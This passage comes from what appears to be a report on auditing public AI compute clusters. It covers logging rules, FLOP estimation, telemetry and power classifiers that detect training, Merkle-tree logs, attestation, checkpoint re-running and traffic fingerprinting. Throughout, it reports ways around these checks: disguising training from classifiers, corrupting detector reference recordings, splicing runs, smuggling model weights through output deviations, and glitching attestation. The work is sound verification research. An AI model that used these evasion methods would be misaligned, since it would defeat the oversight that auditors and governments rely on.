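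This ranking is reasonable for security. An intruder in the management zone can take over the whole machine, whereas one who hijacks a single user's job can do much less. Guo and colleagues also warn against saving space by cutting the logs of privileged commands, because that may be riskier than discarding other events. An auditor who distrusts the operator would agree about privileged commands, but would want far more logs from the computing zone than the ranking provides.

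NIST published the final version on 4 May 2026 (*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026). Like the draft, it adapts 60 controls with guidance or discussion for HPC (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The ranking of the zones given here comes from the draft, and the final text takes precedence where they differ.

#### Duplicates, gaps and deleted logs

HPC clusters have some logging problems that ordinary office networks do not. When a job starts on 250 nodes, each node may log the same event, and Guo and colleagues advise sites to look for such duplicates and remove them. An auditor needs to know whether the site did, because duplicates greatly inflate a count of job starts. But keeping only one of the 250 entries also removes evidence of which nodes took part. The node list in the job record can supply that information, if the auditor trusts it.

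Many clusters also have diskless nodes, which load their operating system over the network and have no permanent storage. When the central logging service is down, an ordinary server can keep its logs on its own disk and send them later, but a diskless node cannot, so an outage can leave a permanent gap. Guo and colleagues urge sites to set early warnings and react quickly when logging fails. An auditor who finds such a gap should check whether all diskless nodes stopped sending logs together, as they would in a real outage, and which jobs the scheduler recorded in those hours.

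An auditor can examine logs only if the organisation has kept them. The draft lets each organisation set its own retention periods, and an organisation may keep sensitive or useful logs longer than other logs. For details on logging, the draft refers readers to a 2021 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies. OMB withdrew that memorandum on 22 May 2026, 18 days after NIST released the final overlay.

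The replacement, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), requires agencies to keep their logs immediately searchable for at least six months after an event and retrievable from an archive for at least a year. The logs must at least make it possible to determine who performed an operation, which data someone accessed, changed or destroyed, and who changed privilege levels or added or removed equipment. Every entry also needs an accurate time stamp, which helps auditors because they can join telemetry, job records and logins only if the clocks agree.

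A one-year minimum for keeping logs is short for auditing. EuroHPC's larger awards last a year. If an American laboratory ran a similar award and kept only the minimum, the logs from the project's first weeks would already be gone when an audit began after its last day. An agency's general records rules can still require longer retention, and an agency may choose to keep more.

OMB relaxed the old rules because agencies could not afford to store so much data of doubtful use. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed an August 2023 deadline for the highest logging level under those rules. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published detailed guidance for the new rules in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. The deadlines run from that date, so agencies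 are just now reaching the first, which requires usable logs from only half of the equipment in a system's inventory. The share rises to 90 per cent by the summer of 2027.

#### Clusters outside the rules

OMB's memorandum applies to systems that federal agencies own or operate, or that others operate for them. It excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A university or state cluster that only receives federal grants is presumably not covered, so local rules would govern what it records.

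The *UC Event Logging Standard* (2018), from the University of California's Office of the President, sets some strong requirements for systems with sensitive data. A copy of the logs must go to a separate, equally protected device. Where possible, administrators of the most sensitive and critical systems must not be able to delete or change the logs of their own activities. But the standard excludes research computing that does not involve information at Protection Level 3 or higher (higher levels mean more sensitive data). A cluster of any size could therefore be exempt if it trained models only on public web pages.

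The exemption does not apply if the cluster itself has a high availability rating, if a law requires logging, if a security chief asks for it, or if a contract or grant sets conditions that logging would meet. A funder could therefore get the logging it wants by writing it into the grant, without changing university policy.

#### Can security logs show what ran?

Judging by NIST's ranking, security logs alone probably cannot show what ran on the cluster at many sites. If the computing zone has the sparsest logs, an auditor will learn that a user logged in at 09:05 and that the scheduler accepted a job at 09:12, but little about what the job did over the next 30 days.

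Compute nodes may keep some logs even where logging is a low priority, and an operating system can record every program that starts on a node. The University of California's standard includes the application or program used among the details to record with an event, where appropriate. An auditor could use such logs to see that a job launched a known weather model, or that it launched Python.

The second case is the common one in AI, and it doesn't help the auditor much, because almost any AI project launches Python. To learn more, the auditor would need the code, the data or the resulting model. Security logs can show which programs started, if the site records this, but not what those programs computed.

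### Estimating the size of a computation

Even without knowing what a job did, an auditor can estimate how much arithmetic it performed. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the usual formula:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators.

Peak FLOP per second is the most that one accelerator can do according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak which the job achieved on average. For the job in the table above, assume a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so

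10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The number of accelerators and the duration in seconds come from the job record, and the peak performance comes from a data sheet. Utilisation is the least reliable input, and any error in it passes directly into the result.

| Utilisation | Estimated FLOP | Difference from the 40% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10²³ | −50% |
| 30% | 7.8 × 10²³ | −25% |
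| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁴ | +25% |
| 95% | 2.46 × 10²⁴ | +138% |

The last row is there because the term "GPU utilisation" can mislead. NVML also reports a figure by that name, but it measures the share of time in which the GPU was running anything at all. A GPU that spends most of each second waiting for data from its memory can score 95 per cent on this measure while doing 40 per cent of the arithmetic it could do. An auditor who put that NVML figure into the formula would overstate the job's computation by a factor of about 2.4.

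The peak rate is also uncertain, because the job record does not include the number format and an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The format would be in the user's code, and a profiler might record it.

For most purposes an error of 25 per cent hardly matters, because it is too small to confuse this job with one ten times larger, but it can matter near a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a project used all 5,000 accelerators of the invented cluster for 60 days, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, just above the threshold, but 9.1 × 10²⁴ at 35 per cent, just below it. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore have a reason to argue for the lower figure. The operator could settle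 the question by measuring utilisation during the run, which is much easier than reconstructing it a year later.

#### Twice-yearly compute reports

Avellar and Grunewald propose making this calculation routine through "compute provisioning audits." Their proposal is about American export controls and covers commercial cloud companies, not public clusters. If the US Commerce Department let foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they limited how much computing they sold to certain customers, it would need a way to check that they complied.

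The cloud company would collect each customer's allocation logs, billing records and any telemetry, and apply the formula. If it had not measured utilisation, it could use a standard assumption or infer a figure from power consumption. It would add up each customer's jobs and check the total against the accelerator-hours billed. Twice a year it would send the totals and supporting records to the department's export control bureau or to accredited auditors.

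Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective and fairly invasive, and suggest limiting it to customers above a certain size. Because a customer could split its work among several companies, they also want the companies to share information. None of this is in force. As of July 2026, the export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing, and the accreditation system for auditors did not exist.

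A public cluster could adopt the procedure more easily in some respects, since it already ties every job to a project and an application. EuroHPC could add up a company's use across several machines without negotiating with competitors, especially once its planned federated identity exists.

The cross-check would be weaker for a public cluster than for a cloud company. A cloud company's customers pay their bills and have their own copies. Most users of a public cluster pay nothing, and the "billed" hours come from the same scheduler as the job records. Comparing the two would catch arithmetic mistakes, but it would miss a job that an administrator had deleted from the scheduler's database, because the job would be absent from both records. Auditors could ask users for their own totals or compare the scheduler's total with electricity readings.

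A report every six months is also slow. A 30-day run could have ended five months before anyone outside the operator learned of it. That delay is acceptable for checking whether projects stayed within their awards, but too long for stopping a run that should never have started.

### Inferring what kind of work ran

Telemetry can partly fill the gaps in the job records. Training a neural network, running a finished one and simulating the weather produce different patterns of hardware load, and a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, can learn to tell them apart. Running a finished model, or inference, only passes data through the network in one direction. Training adds a pass in the opposite direction to work out how the model should change, and then updates its parameters. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward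 one, so training is hard to disguise as inference without slowing it down.

#### The MIT Supercloud challenge

In an early public test using MIT Supercloud data, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) invited others to identify neural networks from telemetry (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*). They ran 3,430 jobs that trained common networks of 26 types, and labelled the jobs by hand. A classifier had to name the type from about 60 seconds of data from seven GPU sensors, which measured utilisation, memory, temperature and power.

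The best baseline reached 93 per cent on a minute from the middle of the run. It used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and its only inputs were how the seven measurements varied and moved together. On the first minute of a run, the best result was about 83 per cent. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at this stage because they are all loading and preparing data. A brief sample taken as a job starts is therefore less useful to an auditor than one taken later.

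The 93 per cent is impressive for 26 classes, but a classifier may well do worse on a working cluster. The team set up every job in the test itself, and all of them were AI training, so the classifiers never had to tell a language model from other work such as a climate simulation. More than 40 per cent of the jobs trained versions of one image-analysis network, U-Net. Each job on several GPUs also produced several nearly identical recordings. If some of these were among the training examples and others in the test, the score would be too high.

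#### Training or something else

Later experiments tested whether a GPU is training a model at all, which is a simpler question and matters more for regulation. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to data-centre chips. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Using the nine counters mentioned earlier, their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. When they trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 per cent. By contrast, a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

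The classifier's false-positive rate was 3.06 per cent. If that rate held for whole jobs, it would wrongly flag about 300 jobs a month on a cluster that ran 10,000 a month, none of which involved training. Somebody would have to investigate each one, so the classifier is better suited to choosing jobs to review than to proving that a user broke the rules.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own classifier by disguising training as other work. The classifier caught most disguises that were new to it, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest ones, which were designed using knowledge of how an earlier version worked.

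All of this assumes that the counter readings are genuine. They usually are when a user tries to deceive the operator of a public cluster, because the operator controls the software that reads the counters. That control becomes a problem when the operator is the suspect. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work.

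They therefore clamped a current probe, which an auditor could own, around the power supply of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. The update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise because the GPU then mostly waits for its memory and briefly draws less current. In the hardest case, deliberate disguise reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect this dip in current raised it to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. But all the recordings came from one GPU, and an auditor would need physical access to install the probes.

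#### Comparing a job with its declaration

Public clusters normally allow training, so the auditor usually wants to know whether a job matches what the user declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that comes closer to answering this question. He recorded a GPU's supply current while it did only the declared work, which was running a small language model or sitting idle. He then built a detector that needed no examples of forbidden work and raised an alarm whenever the current looked unfamiliar.

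Over 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 5,000 accelerators raised one every 8.8 hours, the cluster would produce about 570 false alarms an hour.

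Mistakes in choosing the reference recordings can make the detector fail. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the GPU was idle. That error is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice. A subtler mistake had a worse effect. He built the detector from only one kind of declared work, then set its alarm threshold using recordings that also contained idle time. Because the idle periods differed from the work used to build the detector, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and never raised an alarm on declared work. The operator can cause a similar failure on purpose by running training while the auditor makes the reference recordings.

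Kimpson suggests occasionally running some known training to check that the detector flags it. The detector with the faulty threshold flagged only 0.17 per cent of such a test, so the auditor would have noticed the fault. The test does not catch every fault, however. A detector whose threshold was set using recordings that contained a small amount of training still recognised openly run training but missed some that ran alongside other work.

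The approach would suit a facility that runs the same few programs all day, such as a commercial data centre that answers queries with one model. A research cluster like Isambard-AI has thousands of users who change their programs constantly, and an auditor could not record a reference for every program. The approach might still work for a single large project with a stable program.

#### One meter for the whole building

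Measuring power where it enters the building avoids the expense of putting a probe on every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular pulse in power use that appears when many GPUs go through the steps of training together. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. One of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

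These figures come from simulated power data for a data centre declared to run only inference. A public cluster may have dozens of legitimate training runs going at once, each with its own pulse in power use, so detecting training there would be no surprise. A building's power meter would be more useful for checking that the scheduler's records account for all the work. For example, it could show a large run at a time when the database lists only small jobs.

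#### Where the patterns stop helping

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures used to distinguish training from inference may grow more alike as methods change. It also notes that developers get more capability from extra computation after training, so a rule based only on detecting training could miss important work.

A more basic limit is that an operator can't tell from power draw and memory use what data a job contains. Rahman and Tajdari count this as an advantage, because an operator can monitor a hospital's job without seeing any patient data. But our company in Porto could also adapt its model with court files it had no right to use, and the telemetry would look much the same as if it had used the Portuguese textbooks named in its application.

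## How outsiders can check the records

If an administrator deletes the record of the 720,000-hour job, the operator's other figures will not reveal the gap. Outsiders can guard against this in several ways. The cheapest methods still rely on the operator's staff to send honest records, while the most ambitious would work even if the whole organisation wanted to deceive the auditor. Methods that rely less on the operator have generally been used less on real clusters.

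### Copies outside the operator's reach

The first precaution is to keep a separate copy of the logs that the cluster's administrators cannot edit, much as the University of California requires for sensitive systems. As soon as the scheduler or a node writes a log entry, it sends a copy to a server that another team runs. If an administrator removes a job from the scheduler's database, the log server still has the entry, and comparing the two reveals the deletion.

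Two teams at one computing centre may report to the same director, who could order both to delete a record. A copy at another institution, such as the funder or a partner university, would survive such an order. Job records are small enough to copy in full. If the cluster ran 10,000 jobs a month, at 2 kilobytes per record, the records would total 20 megabytes a month. Telemetry takes up more space, so an operator might send only summaries. One four-byte reading a second from each of nine counters on every accelerator would fill about 470 gigabytes a month.

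The centre has to send copies of its records to another institution quickly. If it sends them once a month, an administrator has up to a month to change them first. Even if the centre copies each entry immediately, the auditor still has to trust the sending software, which runs on the operator's machines, and the other institution, which could lose or alter its copy.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

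When two copies of a log differ, the auditor needs to tell which one somebody changed. Tamper-evident logs make this possible and take up very little extra space. They use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. Changing a single character in a job record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another record with the same hash as the original.

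In a hash chain, the software computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hash 400 = H(hash 399, entry 400).

Suppose the auditor receives hash 1,000 on Monday, and an administrator alters entry 400 on Tuesday. This changes hash 400 and every hash after it, so hash 1,000 no longer matches the auditor's copy. The administrator could recompute the entire chain in moments, but could not change the 32 bytes that the auditor already has.

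Without that outside copy, the chain proves little. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, notes that hash chains protect entries made before an attacker takes over a machine, but not those made afterwards. It also notes that Amazon's CloudTrail service protects customers' logs with hashes but requires customers to trust Amazon. The hashes are enough for a company worried about its own staff, but they don't help one in a dispute with Amazon. A public cluster that kept its latest hash only on its own servers would likewise require outsiders to trust its operator.

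Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to the chain, an auditor needs every later entry as well, which could mean most of the log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. With eight job records, it works like this:

1. The software hashes each record, which gives H1 to H8.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78.
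3. It does the same again, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. It hashes those two together. The result is the root, and the auditor keeps a copy.

To prove later that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor hashes the record to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result equals the root, record 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the operator computed the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2³⁰ entries (about a billion) needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

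A consistency proof shows that records have been added to a log without changing the earlier ones. For example, a log might have held four records yesterday, with the root hash H1234. Today it holds eight, so the operator supplies H5678, the hash of the four new records, and the auditor checks that H1234 and H5678 combine to give the new root. The check would fail if someone had altered one of the first four records overnight.

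These methods are already in use. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Merkle trees protect billions of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, through a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. Later designs let a log's owner release a verifiable excerpt without exposing the rest, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026). Users of a public cluster could help check its records. Our company in Porto could receive an inclusion proof when its job ended and compare it with the published root, without seeing anyone else's jobs. If an administrator later removed the job from the log, the company would have evidence that it had been recorded.

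An append-only log has to record a job's start, its end and any later correction as separate entries, whereas an accounting database normally overwrites the job's entry when the job ends. A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show different auditors different roots. Publishing every root in one place makes this difficult, and a root by itself reveals nothing about the jobs.

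A tamper-evident log reveals alterations, but it cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If an administrator starts a program on 100 nodes without going through the scheduler, the log has no entry for it and every proof is still valid. The log also cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was recorded, for example because a user charged a commercial job to a university project.

### Attestation

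Attestation lets an auditor check the software that writes the records. When a server starts, a protected part of its hardware hashes the firmware and then the operating system before each runs. These hashes are called measurements. The auditor sends the server a random number, and the hardware signs the number and the measurements with a private key that never leaves the chip. The auditor uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature and compares the measurements with the hashes of approved software. Because the random number is new each time, the operator cannot reuse an old answer.

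*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* combines attestation with a Merkle log. Anyone with the signed record, the list of approved software and the chip maker's certificates could check that the agency had loaded the approved model, scoring rules and prompt, and that nobody had changed the output afterwards.

A measurement is only a hash, so it tells outsiders little unless they can examine the software it was computed from. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, shows that this kind of inspection can work in a large commercial service. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the measurements of each version of the server software in an append-only log and releases the software for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, a device checks that the server's attestation matches a version in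 the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. Outsiders still have to trust Apple's hardware, because Apple both designs the chips and runs the servers.

Apple has an easier task than a research cluster because it writes the software its servers run. Isambard-AI's thousands of users bring their own programs, and no list of approved software could cover them all. But the operator could publish measurements for the parts that users do not write, such as the nodes' operating system, the scheduler and the program that forwards the logs. Attestation would then show that the nodes in the Porto company's job had started with the standard software, including the logging. Diskless nodes would make this simpler because they can all load the same system image.

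Some AI accelerators have begun to support attestation too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the companies that have built or announced versions of confidential computing, which combines attestation with encryption of a running job's data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., April 2025) reported that existing GPU versions did not yet support work spread over several GPUs. Nvidia has since announced confidential computing for a whole rack of 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin systems, but Isambard-AI and many other public clusters have older chips. A GPU's own attestation covers its identity and firmware but not the user's training program, which the processor beside it would have to measure.

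The security record of these features is poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Physical attacks are a particular worry when the operator being checked owns the building. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack that replaces a chip's firmware and briefly disturbs its voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. A hostile state might well do this, but a university seems less likely to do it to 1,362 nodes to misreport who used them. For a public cluster, even imperfect attestation would make casual tampering much more difficult.

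### Compute accounting

Compute accounting can reveal unlogged work because a cluster can supply only a limited number of accelerator-hours in a month. The auditor subtracts the hours the operator can explain from that maximum. For the invented cluster, the calculation might look like this.

| | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity in a 30-day month | 3,600,000 |
| Declared jobs | −3,200,000 |
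| Maintenance and faults | −250,000 |
| Unexplained | 150,000 |

The unexplained part is about 4 per cent of capacity, or 208 accelerators running all month. With the peak rate and utilisation assumed earlier, it could have performed

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 150,000 × 3,600 ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about a fiftieth of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so nobody trained a frontier model in the gap, but it is enough to train a capable smaller language model.

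The missing hours may well have an innocent explanation. Before starting a job on 500 nodes, a scheduler has to hold nodes empty until all 500 are free, and jobs that crash in their first minute may leave gaps between them. To find out whether the accelerators were idle or working, the auditor needs a source other than the scheduler for each line of the table.

The capacity figure depends on the number of accelerators. If the operator had 5,200 and declared 5,000, the calculation would omit 144,000 accelerator-hours a month. An inspector can count the machines but needs to examine them closely. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly helped to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the men replaced servers that had already left with non-working copies bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number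 stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet, examine the stickers and confirm that the equipment works. At a public cluster, undeclared racks are the more likely problem, so the inspector should also ask what is in the rooms that were not shown.

The maintenance figure deserves as much attention as the gap, since it is larger. An administrator could mark 50 healthy nodes as broken and use them for something else. Repair tickets, invoices for spare parts and electricity readings would help expose this.

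Suppose an accelerator draws 100 watts when idle and 600 when busy. Hidden work in the 150,000 hours would use an extra 75,000 kilowatt-hours, compared with 1.92 million for the declared jobs. To detect it with one meter for the whole machine, the auditor would have to predict the consumption of thousands of different jobs to within 4 per cent, which is not realistic. A meter on each node is far more useful, because it can reveal a node that draws full power all night while listed as under repair.

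#### Why the declared hours may be wrong

The largest number in the table comes from the declared jobs. If an auditor counts the operations in these jobs instead of their reserved hours, recomputation can complicate the comparison. In training, the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so many programs discard some and calculate them again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a run that its operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the operations then seem to have no purpose. This can make an honest user look dishonest, and a user who is hiding work can claim that the extra operations were recomputation. An auditor with access to the code can usually settle the question, because the program has to specify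 what it recomputes.

Baker and colleagues suggest a way around this. The auditor works out how many operations the declared job needed, assumes that it ran as efficiently as is realistically possible, and calculates how many hours it should have taken. Any further hours remain unexplained. Take the 720,000-hour job, which performed 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. If a very good programmer could have reached 50 per cent, the job needed only

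1.04 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 576,000 hours,

and 144,000 hours now look suspicious, almost as many as in the entire gap above. An AI company with a large engineering team might accept that standard. On a public cluster, where doctoral students are still learning to write parallel programs, it would produce accusations every week. Baker and colleagues themselves put the range of utilisation at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the program.

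Users or operators can also deliberately inflate a declaration to create room for other work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The operator can claim to have run the same job more often than it did. It can submit code full of useless calculations and never perform them. Or it can declare that a large model produced certain answers when a method needing much less compute could have predicted them. The declared hours add up in all three cases, so the auditor has to test the jobs themselves.

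### Re-running a sample of jobs

A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model, so that it can resume after a crash. An auditor can load one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data until the next, and compare the result with the one on file. Repeating the entire job would be far too expensive, but a random sample of segments is often enough. If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and the auditor tests *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

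1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 5 per cent false, 60 tests give a 95 per cent chance.

Suppose the 720,000-hour job saved a checkpoint every six minutes. That makes 7,200 segments of 100 accelerator-hours each, and repeating 60 of them would take 6,000 accelerator-hours, less than 1 per cent of the original job. But if each checkpoint takes 1 terabyte, the user has to store 7.2 petabytes until the auditor arrives. Saving every six hours instead reduces this to 120 terabytes, but each segment then takes 6,000 accelerator-hours to repeat, and testing 60 of them would mean re-running half the job. An operator that wanted this check would have to settle the interval before the job began. It should also record the hash of each checkpoint in the tamper-evident log straight away, so that nobody can invent the checkpoints later.

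Sampling is unlikely to catch someone who joins pieces of two training runs and presents them as one. Only the segment at the join is false, so testing 60 of 7,200 segments has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues recommend checking every transition with tests that need little computation, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's parameters. They also suggest requiring the starting point and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, which makes it much harder to construct a false history. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these defences.

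The results may also differ slightly even when everyone is honest. Large programs can add numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then produces small differences that grow during training. The auditor needs similar hardware and a tolerance for these differences, but a larger tolerance makes cheating harder to detect.

A public auditor could reserve a few nodes of the same cluster and watch the segment run, or borrow time on another public machine with the same chips, whereas treaty inspectors would need a special data centre that both countries trusted. The auditor can also time the re-run with an ordinary clock. If the segment finishes in three minutes but the job record lists six, that suggests an inflated declaration. Timing would not detect code padded with useless work that really runs, so somebody would still have to read the program. The method also suits climate simulations,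 which save checkpoints too, but it is much less suitable for the hundreds of short experiments that a researcher may run in a week without keeping anything.

### Fingerprinting all traffic in and out

A hidden computation is of little use if nobody can get the result out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore propose a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and keep a fingerprint of all the data that passes. For data on its way out, it would work in four steps:

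1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that the sender may choose freely, such as certain port numbers, because they could contain a hidden message. The operator and the auditor generate the replacement values together. Each commits to a secret random number before seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the pauses between packets could also carry a message.
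3. It hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor.
4. The operator stores the contents. The auditor can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which the operator sends to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the output gives the same hash, without showing the data to the auditor.

The two sides can use optical splitters instead of sharing a trusted chip. These simple components divide the light in a fibre, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere. With 3,200 random challenges, the auditor would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was.

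The design assumes that the cluster answers customers' questions with a language model, that guards make sure no other connection exists, and that the operator keeps everything. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the contents would take up at most 1,260 petabytes a year and that the hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The auditor would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes, but hashing larger batches of packets would greatly reduce this.

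Hashes can also leak information. If each packet contains a single word fragment from a vocabulary of 200,000, the auditor can hash every fragment in advance and look up which one matches the packet's hash. Cankaya and colleagues would put at least ten fragments in a packet or hash many packets together. The same method could work on job records, because someone who knows a cluster's users and projects can guess most of the fields. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it would prevent this.

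Nobody has built the device yet. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Commercial equipment already filters and hashes traffic at such rates, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. A bigger problem is that the facility cannot reproduce a language model's answers exactly. It has to accept small deviations, in which an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information per word fragment. On 200,000 busy GPUs this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Newer software that makes the answers exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage.

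The proposal fits a research cluster poorly. Isambard-AI's users upload their own programs and download every kind of result, all of which the facility would have to be able to reproduce. They can also legitimately take trained models away. A public cluster could adopt the easy part of the proposal by logging a hash of each file that leaves through its data-transfer machines. If the Porto company later sold a model that it had supposedly never trained on the cluster, an auditor could look for the file's hash in the log, although the company could defeat this check by changing a single byte of the file.

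### Which methods a domestic auditor needs

Most research on verification is about treaties between rival states. Baker and colleagues group the verification methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. A public auditor would rank these layers differently than a state checking a rival's compliance would.

| Layer | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues | Value for a domestic auditor |
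|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Severe, unsolved security problems | Useful for checking the standard software |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Low, apart from simple logs of outgoing files |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Unsolved technical problems, limited precision | High for node meters and samples of large jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Depend on how many people know, and on their loyalty | High, and available now |
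| Interviews with staff | Depend on how well people lie | High, and available now |
| National intelligence | Adversarial, and hard for others to verify | None |

Whistleblowing may be weaker at a public cluster than at a large AI company. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4, many of whom might notice a violation. Isambard-AI's centre has about 35 staff, and perhaps only a few of them could run a hidden job. But a small team makes it practical to interview everyone.

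Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible many of these methods were in November 2024 and estimated how long each would take to prepare. They gave high ratings to registers of what chips are used for and to chip counts by inspectors, both of which could be ready within a year. They gave medium ratings to compute accounting, which could also be ready within a year, and to partial re-running, which would take one to five years. These estimates assume an opponent with billions of dollars to spend on evasion. A public auditor can use much weaker tools, because the opponent is a director who favours friends or an administrator who profits on the side.

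Scher and Thiergart also observe that access can substitute for technology that isn't mature yet. An inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a technical method for inferring remotely what it does. States would be unlikely to grant each other that access, but a government can write it into the hosting agreement for a cluster it pays for.

A domestic auditor can probably do without the most ambitious hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly designed processor. The second processor would monitor everything going in and out of the chip, and could certify that a model took less than a certain amount of computation without revealing anything else about it. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys that sign these certificates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying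 Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, still lists tampering and privacy among the open problems. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace today's chips in frontier AI work, though adding it to existing chips would be quicker. They acknowledge that within one country, trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could do the checking instead.

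Sensors that the auditor owns are closer to being ready for use, but their reference recordings are easy to corrupt. In Kimpson's experiment, mixing about 90 seconds of training into the half hour of recordings used to set the detector's threshold was enough to make it miss one kind of hidden training.

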